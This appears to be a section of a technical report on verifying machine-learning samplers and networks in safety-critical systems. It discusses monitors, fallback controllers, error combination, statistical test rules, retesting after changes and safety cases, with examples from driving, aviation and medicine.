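Safety engineers can reasonably reply that the target applies to the whole system, and that they rarely expect one component to meet it alone. Suppose a generator proposes an unsafe path once in 1,000 hours and a separate monitor fails to stop one unsafe path in a million. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe path gets through once in a billion hours. To show each rate with 95% confidence, the generator must run for about 3,000 hours without proposing an unsafe path, and the monitor must stop about three million unsafe paths without missing one. The confidence that both rates hold is then at least 90%.

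Under ISO 26262, engineers can divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements that each meet the less demanding ASIL B process. Aviation practice similarly allows two independent level B functions to protect against a catastrophic failure. EASA is stricter about machine learning. Its Issue 02 rules out lowering the level of any item inside a machine-learning component, but does not exclude a conventional monitor outside it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 would allow a one-level reduction when a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

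The arithmetic depends heavily on the generator and the monitor failing independently. If both use the same estimate of a pedestrian's position, and that estimate is wrong once in 100,000 hours in a way that defeats both, the system fails at least that often, however well each part did in its own tests. That rate is 10,000 times the limit.

A monitor also has to be able to recognise a bad output. It can reject a path that comes too close to a pedestrian, but it can't reject a traffic scene for being too common, because each scene is legal. If the frequencies of a generator's outputs matter, adding a monitor that checks them one at a time does not reduce what has to be proved about the sampler.

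## Which parts of the pipeline do these methods cover, and what handles their failures?

No single method covers a whole pipeline, so engineers have to combine several and plan for when one gives a wrong answer.

| Stage | Methods that reach it | What they assume | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Comparison with crash, traffic or patient records | Future use resembles the records | Rare events with few records |
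| Data | Checks of coverage, balance and labels | Engineers have described the conditions of use well | Cases that nobody collected |
| Training | Learning theorems, formally verified training code | Examples come independently from the right population | Most large networks |
| Trained network | Neural network verifiers, limits on bad outputs, held-out tests | The verified file matches the running network | Whether its probabilities are right |
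| Random bits | Laboratory evaluation, health tests | The model of the noise source is right | Later processing, repeated seeds |
| Sampler | Barbarik2 and its successors, machine-checked proofs, Token-DiFR | Subquery consistency, a correct compiler and chip, or a sound reference copy | Small errors and untested problems |
| Output filter | Proof of the rule, recalculated frequencies | The rule covers every dangerous output | Harm from legal outputs |
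| Surrounding system | Simulation, hazard analysis, monitors | Scenes have realistic frequencies | Interactions that nobody foresaw |

The connections between stages can fail too. Anthropic's number-format mismatch arose between the network's probabilities and the code that ranked them, and checking each part separately could have missed it.

A failed check also has to show engineers which stage to fix. In the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues describe, a model that fails verification goes back for more data or more training, but neither would repair a faulty sampler.

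### How errors combine

Consider a model whose distribution is 0.3 from the true one in total variation distance, with a sampler whose output is within 0.01 of the model's distribution. By the triangle inequality, the output is between 0.29 and 0.31 from the truth, so a perfect sampler would reduce the error by at most 0.01. CrashSim's output was 0.093 from the real distribution of crash types. Even if its sampler contributed 0.01, at least 0.083 would come from other stages.

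Relative errors in the model and the sampler multiply. If the model assigns a hazard twice its true probability and the sampler's probabilities are within 10% of the model's, the hazard can appear up to 2.2 times as often as it should.

A filter that discards outputs and draws again can magnify an earlier error. If the filter would keep a share p of a correct sampler's outputs, filtering multiplies the faulty sampler's distance from its target by at most 1/p. For example, the faulty traffic sampler is 0.05 from its target. A filter that keeps only scenes with a pedestrian would keep 30% of a correct sampler's scenes, and the distance among the scenes it keeps is 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17.

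Errors build up over a sequence, so a distance of 0.0001 per token can become 0.2 over 2,000 tokens. Keeping the whole text within 0.01 would require a distance of at most about 0.000005 for each token, whatever text came before it.

### What to do about wrong verdicts

Meel and colleagues call for frameworks to handle failures but don't design one. Repeating the test is an obvious first step, and the rule for combining the verdicts matters a great deal. The table uses Barbarik2's experimental settings and assumes equal weights. The last column covers the earlier example of a company that tests 10 samplers close to their targets and 90 far from them, with errors at their permitted limits.

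| Rule | Accepts a far sampler | Rejects a close sampler | Draws | Bad samplers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, δ = 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 86,000 | 69% |
| Five passes out of five | 0.032% | 67% | up to 430,000 | 1% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 6% | up to 430,000 | 36% |
| One run, δ = 0.00032 | 0.032% | 0.032% | 810,000 | 0.3% |

Requiring five passes suits a team that can tolerate rejecting some good samplers. By the published formulas, a single stricter run limits the chance of both accepting a bad sampler and rejecting a good one, but it needs about twice as many draws as five ordinary runs combined. It's usually the better choice when draws are easy to produce.

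These figures assume that the runs use independent random numbers and that the team fixes the rule in advance. A developer who reruns a failed test until it passes has up to a 67% chance of getting a bad sampler through within five attempts. Recording every verdict, including failures, prevents this.

Repeating a test doesn't help when the assumption behind it is false. A sampler that samples well from Barbarik2's rewritten formulas but badly from the original isn't subquery consistent, and it could pass five hundred times in a row. Better evidence would come from a test with a different weakness, such as one that uses the harder formulas on which CMSGen failed, or from a proof that doesn't need the assumption.

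### A statistical guarantee in two steps

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods can't provide the guarantees such systems need. They propose analysing the whole system first and then the learned component by itself, with a guarantee of the same form at both levels:

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

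For a component, err is the probability of a wrong answer in operation. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, engineers would have more than 95% confidence that the component is wrong, on average, at most once in 1,000 uses. At the system level, err measures the error in judging whether the system meets a requirement about behaviour over time, such as braking within a second of a pedestrian appearing.

The system's requirement can describe the component by its average error rate or by an error limit for a particular input. The average rate is enough if the component's failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. The analysis needs the limit for the particular input if failures can be related, for example when fog can make the camera and another sensor fail together.

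Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a neural network to meet such a guarantee alone, because its failures are too easy to find. They pair it with a run-time monitor, a program that checks the network while it operates. Engineers record the network's internal values on known inputs, group similar ones, and put a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if the network's internal values fall in a positive box, where its earlier decisions were good, and rejects it if they fall in a negative box, where its earlier decisions were bad.

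The guarantee then requires estimates of how often a box gives the wrong verdict and how reliably the monitor recognises inputs that belong in the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation combining these estimates for future work, so the method doesn't yet provide the full guarantee.

It would also take a lot of data. About 3,000 fresh inputs without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that one box's error rate is at most 0.1%. If 100 boxes were each tested this way, about five of those limits could be wrong. To have 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold, each box would need about 7,600 error-free inputs, drawn with the same frequencies as in real use.

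The method suits classifiers better than samplers because it requires a correct answer for each input, and a legal traffic scene can't be judged right or wrong on its own.

### Carrying error rates into a hazard analysis

Safety engineers routinely use hardware failure rates to calculate the probability of a hazard. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose doing the same with learned classifiers:

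1. Engineers train the classifier and measure its errors in controlled experiments.
2. They calculate a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on its error rate for new inputs. It consists of the measured rate plus an allowance that depends on the type of model and the training data.
3. If the bound is too high, they add data and repeat.
4. They allow for failures of the computer that runs the classifier, and carry the result into the probability of the hazard, which must not exceed a tolerable rate.

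The calculation requires test data that match real use. Kaindl and Kramer recognise that adding unusual cases in step 3 may break that match, and that bounds for deep networks still differ from measured errors "by magnitudes". If a bound is 100 times the measured error rate, a network with a measured rate of 1% has a bound of 100%, which doesn't exclude any error rate. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't include an experiment.

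Later work discusses both difficulties. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the link between error rates on a dataset and error rates in operation as an open challenge. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a calculation that can also start from the tolerable probability of an accident. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the accident, and divide that probability among the components.

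*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through such a calculation for a system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs during taxiing. The network examines 12 images of a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000.

If the network misses each image independently with probability 10%, the chance of seven or more misses is about one in 20,000, which meets the target. Pai therefore sets 10% as the highest acceptable miss rate per image. Estimating the rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, takes 26,393 independent test images.

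But consecutive video frames are not independent. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges the dependence and concludes that the calculation can set the requirement but can't show that the network meets it. Verifying the network requires realistic, correlated images.

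A component that draws at random adds some independence, because repeated draws on the same image can give different answers. This helps only if each draw uses fresh random numbers, and it doesn't help when the image is so poor that nearly every draw is wrong.

A fault tree can also include the people who use the output. In the medical example in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a patient receives the wrong prescription only if the program is wrong and nobody notices. If the program is wrong 2% of the time and clinicians miss 5% of its errors, the combined rate is 0.1%. But a faulty sampler may produce an incorrect probability of sepsis that looks plausible. If clinicians miss half of such errors, the combined rate is 1%.

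### Monitors and fallbacks

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, is a common design for using an unverified component safely. The unverified component controls the system until the system approaches the edge of a safe region. A decision module then switches to a simpler, verified controller. Engineers have extended the design to flight control and spacecraft.

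The switch has to happen early enough for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car may travel another two metres before the next check. For the car to stop two metres from a pedestrian, the fallback must take over at least 29 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error and slow brakes.

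*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing monitors for detecting a component's mistakes rather than signs that the system is approaching danger. Misclassifying a distant tree as a post, for example, may not affect how a car drives. Bensalem and colleagues likewise suggest ignoring errors that don't change the control decision, switching to a basic controller for those that do, and using both kinds of error to improve the design.

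A monitor can sometimes replace a proof about every possible situation with a series of smaller proofs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that, at each step, calculates a region containing every state the system could soon reach and checks the mathematical conditions for safety only there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computing.

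Monitors can also fail. *GURU* notes that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty becomes less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. It also points out that identical copies of a program share its faults, so a fallback that uses the same faulty sampling library offers little protection.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) analyses a braking system in which a detector for unfamiliar inputs makes a missed obstacle less likely but unnecessary braking more likely. If a planner generates ten paths a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the fallback stops the car about every 17 minutes, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

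For a sampler that produces evidence, the fallback might be a slow exact sampler or a stored set of checked scenes. The stored set should not replace rejected outputs one at a time, because this changes how often each kind of scene appears. If the monitor rejects 2% of scenes and the program substitutes clear daytime ones, the total variation distance can grow by up to 0.02. When a fault is found only after testing, the safest response is to withdraw the estimated failure rate and run the tests again.

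### Retesting after a change

A change can invalidate some evidence and leave the rest intact.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, chip or batch size | Statistical tests of the running program | Proofs about the source code |
| Temperature, item weights or filter | Tests against the old target | Sampler proofs that cover every setting |
| Retrained network | Network proofs and estimates of model error | Proofs and tests of the drawing code |
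| New roads, patients or users | Estimated failure rates | Proofs for every input in a stated range |

Kaindl and Kramer cite a strict precedent in IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard. An informative annex lets engineers estimate software reliability from past use, but only if the software has not changed at all. Under that rule, the past record of Anthropic's token-selection code would have stopped counting when engineers rewrote the code in August 2025.

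A stricter test takes longer. On the slow benchmark mentioned earlier, Barbarik2 took under two hours to accept wUniGen, quick enough to repeat before every release. At that speed, the strictest settings considered earlier, which require seven billion draws, would take about 16 years. Frequent testing also needs a lower δ, because with δ = 0.2 a weekly test could wrongly reject a good sampler about ten times a year.

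### The safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Developers maintain the safety case from the start of the project until they retire the system.

For the traffic generator, the main claim might be that the estimated failure rate is within a stated margin of the true one. Supporting claims would cover how well the target distribution matches road records, how far the sampler's output is from that target, whether the seeds are independent and how the estimate is corrected for any filter. Each claim would need to state its evidence, its assumptions, the changes that would invalidate it and what to do if it proves false. If a sampler turns out to be faulty, engineers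 can then find every conclusion that relied on it.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates such cases automatically. Engineers divide a system into components and state what each must do under given conditions. They support each statement with a proof, simulated tests or an explicit assumption, and the tool calculates what follows for the whole system. If perception works in at least 96% of runs and the brakes in at least 99%, both work in at least 95%, even if their failures are related. Confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8%.

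The main example is a simplified emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser is accurate without rain or snow, and a learned camera system has no accuracy guarantee. The program uses the median reading. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The proof of this covered 35% of the scenes, so all eight hours of simulation went to the other 65%.

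The tool established that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. Fifteen minutes of this approach gave a better result than eight hours of testing the system as a whole. When a component changes, engineers need to renew only the evidence about that component. New proofs may also be getting quicker to write. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, but an AI coding tool wrote the proofs for a similarly complex drone example in minutes, and Lean checked them.

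The result still allows a failure in about one run in 18, which is far from a typical safety target. The sensors were simulated, the manufacturers' guarantees were assumed, and Vin and colleagues leave a larger industrial study for future work.

Generative components make a safety case harder to write. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety-case practice relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which generative systems lack. It proposes a reusable template and a classification of claims, arguments and evidence. A template can help a team organise a sampler's test results, but the team still has to decide how far from the target is acceptable.

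### Verify the sampler or bound the whole system?

Some engineers would leave the sampler unverified and limit what its output can do. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues for safety limits around components that nobody can fully verify, because the proof can then focus on the conditions for safe operation.

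The way errors combine supports this view. If the model is off by 0.3, money spent reducing the sampler's error from 0.01 to 0.001 would do more good elsewhere. The median filter also shows that a system can sometimes tolerate a component with no guarantee. A limit on the system's behaviour can still hold after a change of model or compiler if the code that enforces it still works.

The case for verifying the sampler is strongest when the harm can't be seen in any single output, such as when a diagnostic program samples sepsis as a diagnosis too rarely or smoothing noise has the wrong spread. Samplers are also comparatively small and reusable, so one proof can cover many products, whereas developers usually have to rebuild a system-level argument for each product.

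Bensalem and colleagues describe a related disagreement about safety. On the "binary" view, engineers establish a definite boundary and operate inside it. On the "probabilistic" view, which they favour for complex AI systems, the boundary is too uncertain, so engineers should measure the likelihood of failure. A hard limit on a car's path fits the binary view, while a requirement on how often a sampler produces each output is inherently probabilistic.

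For a path planner, it makes sense to build the monitor and fallback first, since they can stop a dangerous path whether the network or the sampler caused it. For a program that produces a probability, a failure rate or a certificate, the sampler needs checking first. Many teams will need to do both, because measuring the whole system's performance usually requires random scenes. Vin and colleagues' guarantees, for example, assume that their simulator draws test runs independently and from the stated distribution.
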